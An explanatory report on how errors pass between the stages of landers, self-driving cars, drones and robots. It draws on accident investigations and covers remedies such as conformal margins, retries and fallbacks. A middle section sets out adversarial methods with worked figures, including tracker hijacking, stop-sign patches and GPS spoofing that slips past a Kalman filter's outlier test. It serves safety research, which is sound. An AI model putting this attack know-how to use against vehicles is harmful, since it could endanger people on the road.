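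The remaining steps took 8 seconds. The lander's estimated altitude was negative, which was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it and started the thrusters. The software was supposed to stop them once the lander's energy, calculated from its altitude and vertical speed, fell below a threshold. The negative altitude made the calculated energy strongly negative, so the software stopped the thrusters after 3 seconds, the shortest time it allowed. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they should have run for 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

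Almost every part had worked. The inertial unit behaved normally, the radar gave consistent distances, and the software followed its specification, which contained the mistake. The errors arose in the hand-offs between parts, which the tests had largely missed. After the inertial unit was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved at saturation. Engineers could not feed simulated movement into the unit on the ground test bench, so it was never included in a closed-loop test. They relied on a simulation of the whole descent, but its parachute model left out the canopy's pulsing at supersonic speed. The board concluded that this pulsing alone could explain the fast rotation. When NASA ran its own, more detailed parachute model after the crash, the rotation exceeded the unit's limit in many runs.

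Simple checks could have stopped the error from spreading. Tolker-Nielsen recommends that software reject a negative altitude, or one that drops from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second. The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was not upside down, because an upside-down lander would not have received echoes from the ground. After rejecting the false altitude, the lander would still have needed a correct one. The board believes that the software could have used the radar to make a new estimate of the tilt, and that the lander might then have landed safely.

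The board also points out that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would have succeeded and engineers would probably never have discovered the poor parachute model or the faulty response to disagreement between sensors. The number of accidents is therefore a poor guide to the number of systems with such faults.

### Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table uses the car's records, as published in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

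| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the left lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
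| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The software normally used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. But whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. A single position gives neither speed nor direction, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

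When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the object would move as others of its class usually do. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally travels along it, so the software predicted a path parallel to the car's, but the woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough, because the software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path only if it kept classifying someone as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. A test that checks only whether the sensors detect an object would have scored most of the car's approach as a success, because the software lost the information later, between classification and forecasting.

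At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over, but no warning sounded when the delay began.

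With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car had been travelling at 72 kilometres per hour about four seconds before impact, but it had slowed for a planned right turn and hit the woman at 63.

The one-second delay was probably less harmful than the wrong predictions before it. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 kilometres per hour. If it had forecast her path correctly 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away, it could have stopped in about 42 metres under the same limits.

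The car's factory-fitted emergency braking could have prevented the crash, because it did not depend on Uber's forecasts. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because its radar might have interfered with Uber's and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the system on. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research group also repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

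Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Because Uber changed several stages together, the simulation does not show which change would have been enough. Replacing one stage at a time might have shown this.

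The software errors are well documented, but they explain only part of why the pedestrian died. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or slow down. The contributing causes included Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

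Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, but investigators can't calculate the failure rate from that number because nobody counted how often someone crossed in front of a car there. Operators reported occasionally meeting such pedestrians. To estimate how often the chain of errors led to danger, investigators would have needed records of those encounters, including the ones where the operator braked or the pedestrian waited.

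### A lander that rejected a correct altitude

Schiaparelli's software combined an accurate radar reading with a wrong attitude. In 2023, another lander crashed because its software ignored an accurate reading altogether.

Hakuto-R Mission 1, built by the Japanese company ispace, was descending towards the Moon on 26 April (Japan time) when it crossed a crater rim. The ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude rose by the same amount. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software treated this jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altimeter's readings from then on. Without them, it could not correct its altitude estimate, which reached zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up.

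The controller then did what would have been correct just above the ground. SpaceNews reports that the lander kept descending at about 1 metre per second until it ran out of fuel. At that speed, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the surface. It fell the rest of the way and hit the Moon at over 100 metres per second.

The engineers had added the filter to protect the lander from a broken altimeter. Like a test for false loop closures, the filter could reject a correct measurement because it contradicted a wrong estimate.

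After the main design review in February 2021, the company had moved the landing site from a plain with few craters to the inside of a large crater. Its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. A simulated flight over the real crater rim could have exposed the problem before launch. A check that compared the sudden rise with a terrain map could also have exposed it, since a working altimeter should measure a 3-kilometre jump at a 3-kilometre cliff.

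### A Cruise car that moved again after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres.

A technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, released by Cruise (2024), traces the second movement to two errors. The software's tracked position for the woman no longer matched her actual position, so the collision detector registered a side impact. After a side impact, the program called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

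By this account, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. The software had also repeatedly failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian, the same kind of mistake that mattered so much in Tempe. Exponent found that these failures did not contribute to the second movement, because after a collision the program treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

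A check designed for another purpose eventually stopped the car when the woman's body made one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. Her legs were visible in a side camera throughout. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without that check the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. He argues that after a possible collision with a pedestrian, the car should have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff before it moved again.

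Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

Investigators also examined whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it could have stopped in time if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. It started braking about half a second after she landed. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Koopman points to earlier warnings, since the car had tracked her as she stopped in the next lane with another vehicle approaching.

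### Ingenuity over bare sand

The cause of the accident on the last flight of Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter on Mars, is less certain. The helicopter damaged its rotor blades while landing from its 72nd flight on 18 January 2024, according to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024).

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity estimated its movement by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. Mars Daily's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* reprints an account from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which investigated the accident on the helicopter's last flight. Engineers had designed the tracking system for flat ground with plenty of pebbles. That design suited the first five flights, but by the last one Ingenuity was flying over steep sand ripples with few features to track.

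Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, thinks the navigation system most likely got too little information from the sand, but says that several explanations fit the data. He told a scientific meeting that steep slopes may also have contributed, according to SpaceNews. The investigators had no witnesses and no aircraft-style flight recorder, so they could not reconstruct the accident as completely as the one in Tempe.

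If Grip's explanation is right, the helicopter had too few features to track, like a robot in a smooth tunnel. A robot on the ground can stop when this happens, but a helicopter in flight still has to land, so a warning would help most if it came early enough to choose a route or landing place with more texture. The original design was adequate for its intended terrain, but a test on pebbly ground would not have shown how it performed over sand.

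### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Public records of more recent failures often fall well short of tracing the error from one stage to the next. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic.

Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

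The published statements do not identify which stage failed. The closest thing to an explanation is a recall that Waymo filed in June, after similar incidents in the spring. According to the filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

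These reasons involve different stages. If a car doesn't recognise a row of cones as a closure, that is a perception error, which leads its planner to choose a route through the closed lanes. Entering a recognised closure to avoid something else is a planning error, and it can happen even with perfect perception. Because the filing uses "and/or", it doesn't show whether an error passed from one stage to the next in any particular incident.

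The filing also describes the software before Waymo updated it. Freeway rides resumed in July, and according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents happened despite the corrective measures. The update may have fixed only part of the old problem, or the cars may have entered the closure for a new reason. The attempt to pass the police cars could have a different cause. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need a record like the one they had in Tempe, showing how the software classified the cones and patrol cars and what path it planned around them.

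Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Federal data show that the crash rate per million miles is falling (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put more cars on the road.

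A good average can hide repeated failures in one situation, as with average scores in driving tests. Suppose one in every 10,000 kilometres driven is in a freeway construction zone, and cars crash there 100 times as often as elsewhere. The overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%. If a car enters a closed lane where people are working but hits nobody, the crash rate does not change at all.

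## Errors caused on purpose

The errors that caused the crash in Tempe were accidental, but an attacker can choose the stage where an error starts and can try to choose its size and timing. In an adversarial attack, someone alters a network's input to make it give a wrong output, for example by putting a printed pattern on a stop sign. Researchers usually measure these attacks by the network's output, such as the share of images in which a detector misses the sign. But the car's tracking, planning and control process that output before the car brakes, so a missed sign may not change the braking.

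### How tracking absorbs missed detections

Detectors make mistakes even without an attacker, so engineers design trackers to tolerate them. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes typical settings for a camera that takes 30 images a second. The tracker starts following an object after 6 detections in a row and drops it only after 60 images (2 seconds) without one. To make the object disappear, an attacker must fool the detector 60 times in a row. If the attack's success on each image is independent of the others, an attack that works on 90% of images has a 0.2% chance of fooling the detector on all 60, and one that works on 98% has a 30% chance.

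The same tolerance can prolong an error when a box is misplaced rather than missing. The tracker calculates a wrong speed from the box and may keep predicting false movement for up to 2 seconds. On recorded street videos, Jia and colleagues misled the tracker this way by fooling the detector in only two or three images on average. With three images, they succeeded almost every time, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time.

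In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether missed detections change how a car drives. They printed stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks, filmed them on a real road, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then made a simulated car miss its stop signs at the same rates, while the rest of its software worked normally. The most successful attack hid the sign in 71% of images, averaged over distance. But none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 40 to 56 kilometres per hour, as long as it could stop for an unaltered sign at that speed.

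Much of that 71% came from distances where the attack made no difference. The detector in that test couldn't find even an unaltered sign more than 20 metres away, but the average included every miss there as a success for the attack. By the same measure, an unaltered sign would have scored about 66%. Another attack hid the sign in 62% of images at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 10% at 15 to 20 metres. The car needed about 15 metres to stop from 48 kilometres per hour, so the tracker had already found the sign by the time the car had to brake.

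The researchers then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole car, which raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. In one case, the redesigned attack hid the sign in 62% of images, up from 41%, and the car committed a violation in all ten runs at 56 kilometres per hour, up from none.

One of the older attacks also caused violations in half of the runs with gentle braking and a tracker that dropped an object after five missed images, but it caused none with hard braking. An older attack that hides pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of runs. The simulation dropped detections at random, but real misses may come in longer sequences, which a tracker is less able to compensate for.

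Commercially sold cars have shown similar resistance. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of published attacks on four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked every time. The researchers attribute much of the resistance to the way many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

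An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a false sign has to work only once. If there are ten such moments with independent outcomes, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall 35% of the time, while a false sign that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 65% of the time. These tests checked which signs the car displayed, so they don't show how a car would have driven.

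### When combining sensors amplifies a false signal

A self-driving car usually combines satellite positioning with laser scans and inertial sensors, so that one false signal can't determine its position. The most common method is a Kalman filter, which stores an estimate x and its variance P. In one dimension, a new measurement z with variance R changes them as follows:

K = P / (P + R)

x_new = x + K × (z − x)

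P_new = (1 − K) × P

The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It is high when the current estimate is uncertain or the measurement is precise. Many filters also reject a measurement as an outlier if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds 3.84, which happens to about 5% of ordinary measurements.

Suppose a car correctly estimates that it is in the middle of its lane. A false satellite signal then places it 40 centimetres to the left, with a stated typical error of 10 centimetres, so R is 100. If the car's own estimate has a typical error of 5 centimetres, P is 25 and the test gives 1,600 / 125 = 12.8, so the filter rejects the signal. If the typical error is 20 centimetres, P is 400 and the test gives 1,600 / 500 = 3.2, so the filter accepts the signal. K is then 0.8, and the estimate moves 32 centimetres to the left.

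This step also lowers P to 80, so the filter treats its wrong estimate as fairly precise. An accurate laser measurement, also with a typical error of 10 centimetres, then places the car in the middle of the lane. The test gives 32² / 180 ≈ 5.7, so the filter rejects the measurement. The Hakuto-R lander's software rejected its altimeter's readings for a similar reason, though nobody had sent the lander a false signal.

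Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in the localisation software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They replayed a four-minute drive and searched for the false satellite positions that would cause the largest error in each ten-second period. In 76% of the periods, even the worst false signal could not shift the estimate by the 90 centimetres needed to put a car off a local road. In 14%, the error grew exponentially to more than 2 metres, and the filter eventually rejected the laser measurements.

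These periods mostly occurred when the filter and the laser positioning were both unusually uncertain. On an artificial drive with no sensor noise, the error never reached 8 centimetres. Ordinary noise, which combining sensors is supposed to reduce, therefore creates the moments when one sensor can take over.

Such moments may be short, but an attacker can wait for one. With the best settings for each of six recordings, at least 97% of simulated attacks lasting up to two minutes produced an error large enough to take the car off the road. The controller would then steer the real car off course in the opposite direction.

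Researchers have rarely tested attacks on systems that combine sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 had been tested on combined sensors. For the other 55, it is unclear whether a second sensor would compensate for the error.

### False data from other robots

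A robot can also receive false data from another robot, and the defences against accidental false loop closures are not designed for this.

Holden and colleagues simulated five Moon rovers that reported their own routes and their sightings of each other. One or two rovers reported a false route, as an operator might do to hide a trip into a restricted area. When two rovers reported false routes, their false sightings of each other matched. The researchers compared two standard defences, pairwise consistency and graduated non-convexity, with their own method.

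| Method | Sightings include | False measurements caught | Rejected measurements that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise consistency | Distance, direction and orientation | 6% | 38% |
| Graduated non-convexity | Distance and direction | 6% | 17% |
| Graduated non-convexity | Direction only | 5% | 19% |
| Holden and colleagues' method | Distance and direction | 90% | 90% |
| Holden and colleagues' method | Direction only | 74% | 76% |

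The standard defences missed almost all the false data, and most of the measurements they rejected were genuine. In one example, four measurements support a rover's false route and two genuine sightings contradict it. Software designed to reject as few measurements as possible will reject the two genuine ones. Pairwise consistency is also weak here because it checks only sightings for errors and assumes that the route a rover reports for itself is correct.

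Holden and colleagues' method accepts or rejects all of a rover's data together instead of judging each measurement separately. It tries different groups of rovers, looking for one in which the members' sightings of each other match their reported routes but sightings between members and outsiders don't. It then discards everything the outsiders reported and reconstructs their routes from the members' sightings, assuming that each rover moves smoothly. This works only if no more than half of the rovers send false data.

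In a test based on the real routes of three rovers, the method correctly showed that one had entered a restricted area. Because the method reconstructs routes afterwards, the study doesn't show how much false data would harm a map that robots are using. Even with the standard defences, the estimated positions of the other rovers stayed fairly accurate, and the large errors were in the routes of the rovers that sent false data.

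### Attacks on drones, small robots and robot arms

Research on robots other than cars has started to measure whole-task results, and in some of these robots little stops an error from affecting movement. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone typically judges its distance by the size of the box around the person and flies forwards or backwards to keep that size constant, so a tracking error leads almost directly to a flight error.

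In real flights, the researchers made a drone they had built fly dangerously close to its target in every test. They knew which tracking network this drone used. They also succeeded with three commercial models without knowing the drones' software, and some demonstrations ended with the drone captured or crashed.

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small wheeled robot that uses a single neural network to follow a taped track. They searched for small image disturbances that changed the network's steering output, then simulated the robot driving with each one. Typically, 70% of the disturbances sent the robot off the track, while the rest changed the output without making it fail.

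The researchers also tried 60 of these disturbances on the real robot. When the simulation had predicted a failure, the real robot failed about 95% of the time. But the simulation predicted only two thirds of the real failures, so a disturbance that looked harmless in simulation could still make the real robot fail.

Having several cameras can limit how much an attack harms a robot arm's performance. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an attack lowered the task success rate by 14% to 19% when one camera could see the altered object, and by 31% to 40% when three could. The attack did more harm through the cameras on the arm's wrist than through the one above the arm, probably because the arm relies more on the close view.

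*BadWAM* (2026), a study of networks that predict future images along with actions, notes that small changes to an arm's actions may cause a failure only after the network has planned several more times. Testing one action at a time would miss these delayed failures. The study used only simulation because its researchers could not predict how dangerous the failures would be on a real arm.

A test on a physical robot can still measure only one component. In *Banshee* (2026), a commercial drone's built-in tracker switched to the wrong target in 60% of trials during flight, but this doesn't show where the drone would have flown. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) measured larger position errors on a ground robot and a drone under attack. As with accidental errors, the harm from such an error depends on the margins along the route.

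### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

In their February 2026 survey, Ma and colleagues support their claim that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole mainly with arguments rather than measurements. But one counterexample is enough to prove the claim, and Schiaparelli is one.

Tests of single stages are still useful. A stage's safety guarantee usually holds for a certain range of inputs, and engineers could combine the guarantees if every stage kept its output within the range the next one can handle. An attacker tries to push an input outside that range. A Kalman filter, for example, works well when the stated uncertainties are roughly right, but a false satellite signal can come with a small stated uncertainty.

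Ma and colleagues also claim that small errors grow as they pass through perception, decision and action. Errors grew this way in the drones that follow people and, in some periods, in Apollo's localisation, but this is not a general rule. Most of the attacks on commercial cars had no effect. According to Zhang and colleagues, many errors must last for several images and appear close to the vehicle before they cause braking or a collision.

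An attack may also target a network that the vehicle isn't using at the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo uses the forecasting network that earlier research attacked only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack that works on the network alone would therefore have no effect on most marked roads.

The evidence better supports another of Ma and colleagues' claims, that the same action can have very different results in different physical situations. Missing a stop sign at 40 metres may not matter, but missing it just before the car has to brake can make the car run it. A component's accuracy, or an attack's success rate against it, is therefore weak evidence of how the whole vehicle will behave. In the 2023 stop-sign tests at 40 kilometres per hour, one attack hid the sign in 71% of images and caused no violations. Another, against a different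 detector, hid it in 70% of images and caused violations in four of ten runs.

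## Ways to stop errors from building up

Some remedies correct errors within one stage. Robust pose-graph methods reduce the weight of false loop closures, and ERA's map uses later images to remove false obstacles. But errors also build up between stages, when a planner has no measure of how wrong its map might be, or when the arm starts reaching before the robot has checked where its base stopped. Engineers can limit this by passing a measured error margin to the next stage, checking each step and repeating it if needed, switching to a safe action when something seems wrong, or training one network to do the whole job.

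### Obstacle margins with a guarantee

The mug robot's planner can keep an extra margin around every obstacle in case the map shows it slightly out of place. The robot hits things if the margin is too small, but too large a margin makes the planner treat doorways as blocked. Conformal prediction calculates a margin from measured errors without assuming that they follow any particular distribution, such as the normal distribution.

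Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, used it with a network that predicts 3D boxes around chairs. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect N rooms like those the robot will work in, with known obstacle positions. They used 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each.
2. In each room, run the network from many robot positions (they used 2,000). Find the smallest margin that makes the predicted boxes cover all the visible chairs from every position. This is the room's score.
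3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε and take the score at place (N + 1) × (1 − ε) in the list, rounded up.
5. In new rooms, widen every predicted box by that margin on each side.

With 19 rooms and a failure rate of 15%, the margin is the 17th smallest score, because 20 × 0.85 = 17. If a new room comes from the same population as the 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that the margin is large enough is therefore at least 17 in 20, or 85%. A failure rate of 1% would need at least 99 rooms, because with fewer rooms the required rank would be higher than the number of scores.

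The 85% is an average over all the sets of rooms an engineer might have collected, so an unlucky set of 19 tidy rooms would give too small a margin. Dixit and colleagues therefore used a slightly stricter setting, which gives 99% confidence that the guarantee holds for the set of rooms they collected.

On the real robot, the margin was 73 centimetres on each side, so a chair 50 centimetres wide takes up almost 2 metres on the map. As the robot moves, it shrinks this area by keeping a place marked as occupied only if the widened boxes from every view so far cover it. This is safe because the margin works from all positions at once. If every widened box contains the chair, so does the area they share. The planner then stays in free space and avoids any movement that would make a later collision inevitable. Together, these steps keep collisions to at most 15% of new rooms.

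A four-legged robot using this method avoided collisions in 27 of 30 real chair arrangements (90%). This fits the guarantee but only weakly confirms it, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 74% to 97%. The guarantee also applies to whole rooms, so a robot that visits ten new rooms could still hit something in one or two of them.

A more accurate network needs a smaller margin, but rooms used to train it can't also be used for calibration. With 200 rooms for further training and 200 for calibration, the margin was 64 centimetres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of simulated rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 93 centimetres and the robot reached its goal in 76%.

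### When the robot's own movement breaks the guarantee

Suppose an engineer records the network's errors along the mug robot's usual routes and calculates a margin from them. With the new margin, the robot takes wider turns and sees the furniture from different angles, at which the network may make larger errors. The guarantee no longer holds because the calibration data don't represent what the robot now sees.

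Dixit and colleagues base the margin on the error at the worst position in each room, so it is valid whichever route the planner chooses. For comparison, they calculated a margin from errors averaged over positions. This margin was only 2 centimetres on the real robot, which then marked part of a chair as free space in every run and hit a chair in half of them. In simulation, the averaged margin had a target of 15%, but the robot marked occupied space as free in 54% of rooms, and in 64% after a change to one planner setting. With the worst-position margin, the figures were 0% and 2%.

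The method assumes that nothing in the room moves and that the robot knows its position. If its position estimate drifts, the robot combines boxes from different views in the wrong places, and the area where they overlap may no longer contain the chair.

People and other robots add a further problem because they react to the robot's caution. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) propose calibrating repeatedly: the robot drives with one margin, records how the others respond, uses those records to calculate a new margin, and drives again. They prove that the margin settles if each change in it leads to a smaller change in the next one. For example, if widening the margin by 10 centimetres affects the others enough to move the next margin by 5 centimetres, the following changes are at most 2.5 and 1.25 centimetres. If the next margin moved by 12 centimetres instead, the changes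 could keep growing. In simulations with two or three moving agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

A robot can also adjust its margin while it drives, but the margin can grow too large. In *CoCoNav* (2026), a standard adaptive method repeatedly produced an infinite margin when a simulated crowd behaved differently from the one in the calibration data. Two versions with a bounded margin reached the goal in every run. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model's choice of action instead of to distances, so the robot works with a calibrated set of possible actions rather than a single guess.

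### Checking each step and trying again

A wider margin doesn't help a gripper that has closed on air. The robot can instead check whether each step worked before it starts the next one, and repeat the step if it didn't. With one retry, a stage's success rate rises from p to:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × d × r

Here d is the share of failures that the check detects, and r is the share of retries that succeed. Suppose the mug robot's task has five stages that each succeed 80% of the time. If the check detects 90% of failures and 70% of retries succeed, each stage's success rate rises to 92.6%, and the whole task's rises from 33% to 68%.

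Retries help much less when they fail for the same reason as the first attempt. For example, if the robot's base has stopped out of reach of the mug, closing the gripper again from the same place won't work. If only 20% of retries succeed, whole-task success rises to just 41%.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the check in the 68% example wrongly rejects one good result in ten, and repeating the step then works 80% of the time. The success rate falls to 91% for each stage, and from 68% to 62% for the whole task.

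*ANCHOR* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds such checks to a four-legged robot with an arm. After every action, the software uses the sensors to determine the state of the task instead of assuming the action worked. For example, it counts an object as held only if the gripper's motor current indicates a loaded grip and the camera shows the object in the gripper. It then makes a new plan, and the robot carries out only the plan's first action before checking again.

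Before grasping, the robot moves its base to a place where its arm can reach the object in many ways without colliding with anything. If the grasp fails, the robot looks again and retries from nearby. If several retries fail, or if someone has moved the object, it makes a new plan, which may include searching for the object again.

In 60 trials in a laboratory and a home office, the robot completed 71.7% of its tasks with ANCHOR, compared with 53.3% for an adapted version of OK-Robot that tried each step once. The gap was small when the object was in view and within reach (85% compared with 80%), but grew when someone moved or hid the object during the task (55% compared with 25%). ANCHOR's extra steps raised the average time from 2.4 to 3.1 minutes.

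| | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Without base alignment | 53.3% (adapted OK-Robot) | 60.0% |
| With base alignment | 55.0% | 71.7% |

Alignment alone added less than 2 percentage points and recovery alone about 7, but together they added 18. A likely reason is that retrying from a bad position repeats the same failure. With alignment, the robot recovered from 71% of detected problems, compared with 60% without it. The comparison is rough because the samples are small and the adapted OK-Robot also lacked ANCHOR's planner.

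The 71% recovery rate corresponds to r in the formula, because it counts only problems that the robot detected. Jiang and colleagues don't report d, the share of problems the robot detected. Their success rates for finding, aligning, grasping and placing are also hard to interpret, because they multiply to about 52% and so can't be stage-conditional rates for the same runs that gave 71.7%.

### What a second attempt needs to know

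*NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates checks and retries for language models that search simulated houses for one object after another. The model chooses the movements, and separate software estimates the robot's position, builds an occupancy map and stores notes from earlier searches.

When the model stops, a separate session checks camera images to see whether the robot has completed the task. If it finds the task incomplete, the model gets one chance to continue. If a search is making no progress, the software starts a new conversation from the robot's current position, with a note from the old one listing the places searched, the places ruled out by evidence, and the options not yet tried.

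The table shows what happened when the researchers removed or replaced parts of the system. They used Anthropic's Opus 5 on 2,669 tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.5% |
| No check before stopping | 76.1% |
| Fresh start with an ordinary summary of the same length | 73.2% |
| Fresh start with an empty note | 72.9% |
| No fresh starts | 71.1% |
| Fresh start with a note from another task | 68.5% |
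| No memory of earlier tasks | 66.8% |

Retrying with an empty note gained less than 2 points, while retrying with the full note gained more than 10. The note helps because the new attempt can avoid repeating the old search. Retrying with a misleading note was worse than not retrying.

With the full system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 83.7% of single tasks and 36.9% of whole sequences, which averaged about seven tasks. If failures were independent, a sequence of average length would succeed about 27% of the time. The actual rate is probably higher because failures cluster in the harder houses.

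Memory can also spread errors. If the judge wrongly accepts a completed search, the mistake can enter the notes that later searches rely on, and correcting one note may not correct its copies. Checking outcomes made 90.7% of task records accurate, compared with 82.6% when the system accepted every claim.

Stored positions can also become wrong when a loop closure moves the map. *DREAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can rebuild the affected part of its memory when a stored camera pose changes by more than 10 centimetres or 5 degrees. In four real laboratory scenes, it completed 55% to 70% of its tasks, compared with 40% to 60% for an earlier system. The robot also had a new method for finding objects that people had moved, so correcting stored positions accounts for only part of the gain.

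### Alarms and safe fallbacks

When a robot may not get a second attempt, as with a landing spacecraft, engineers add a run-time monitor, which is software that checks for signs of failure during the task, and a safe action for the robot to switch to. Detecting a failure is of little use without a safe action. The Schiaparelli lander's software, for example, detected a disagreement between its sensors but had no safe action to switch to.

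Stopping a robot isn't always safe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride, and that cutting the power may make a robot drop its load. It recommends a ranked list of fallback actions that don't rely on the parts that have failed.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes robot software that plans two routes at every step, a normal one and an emergency one that reaches a safe state without using the camera. Both routes begin with the same command, so the robot can still take the emergency route if an alarm sounds at the next step.

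In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it couldn't safely land. It slowed down, and crossed only once it had found an emergency route to the far side. Another drone planned its emergency landing only after its vision had failed, and it came down on the road.

The researchers also simulated an aircraft that used a camera to steer along a runway. The network that estimated its position had been trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, so its estimates became unreliable in heavy rain or snow. A second network, trained on the same images, tried to reconstruct each new image, and a poor reconstruction meant that the image was unfamiliar. The researchers set the threshold for raising an alarm by using conformal prediction on 100 runs, which limits how often failures occur without an alarm.

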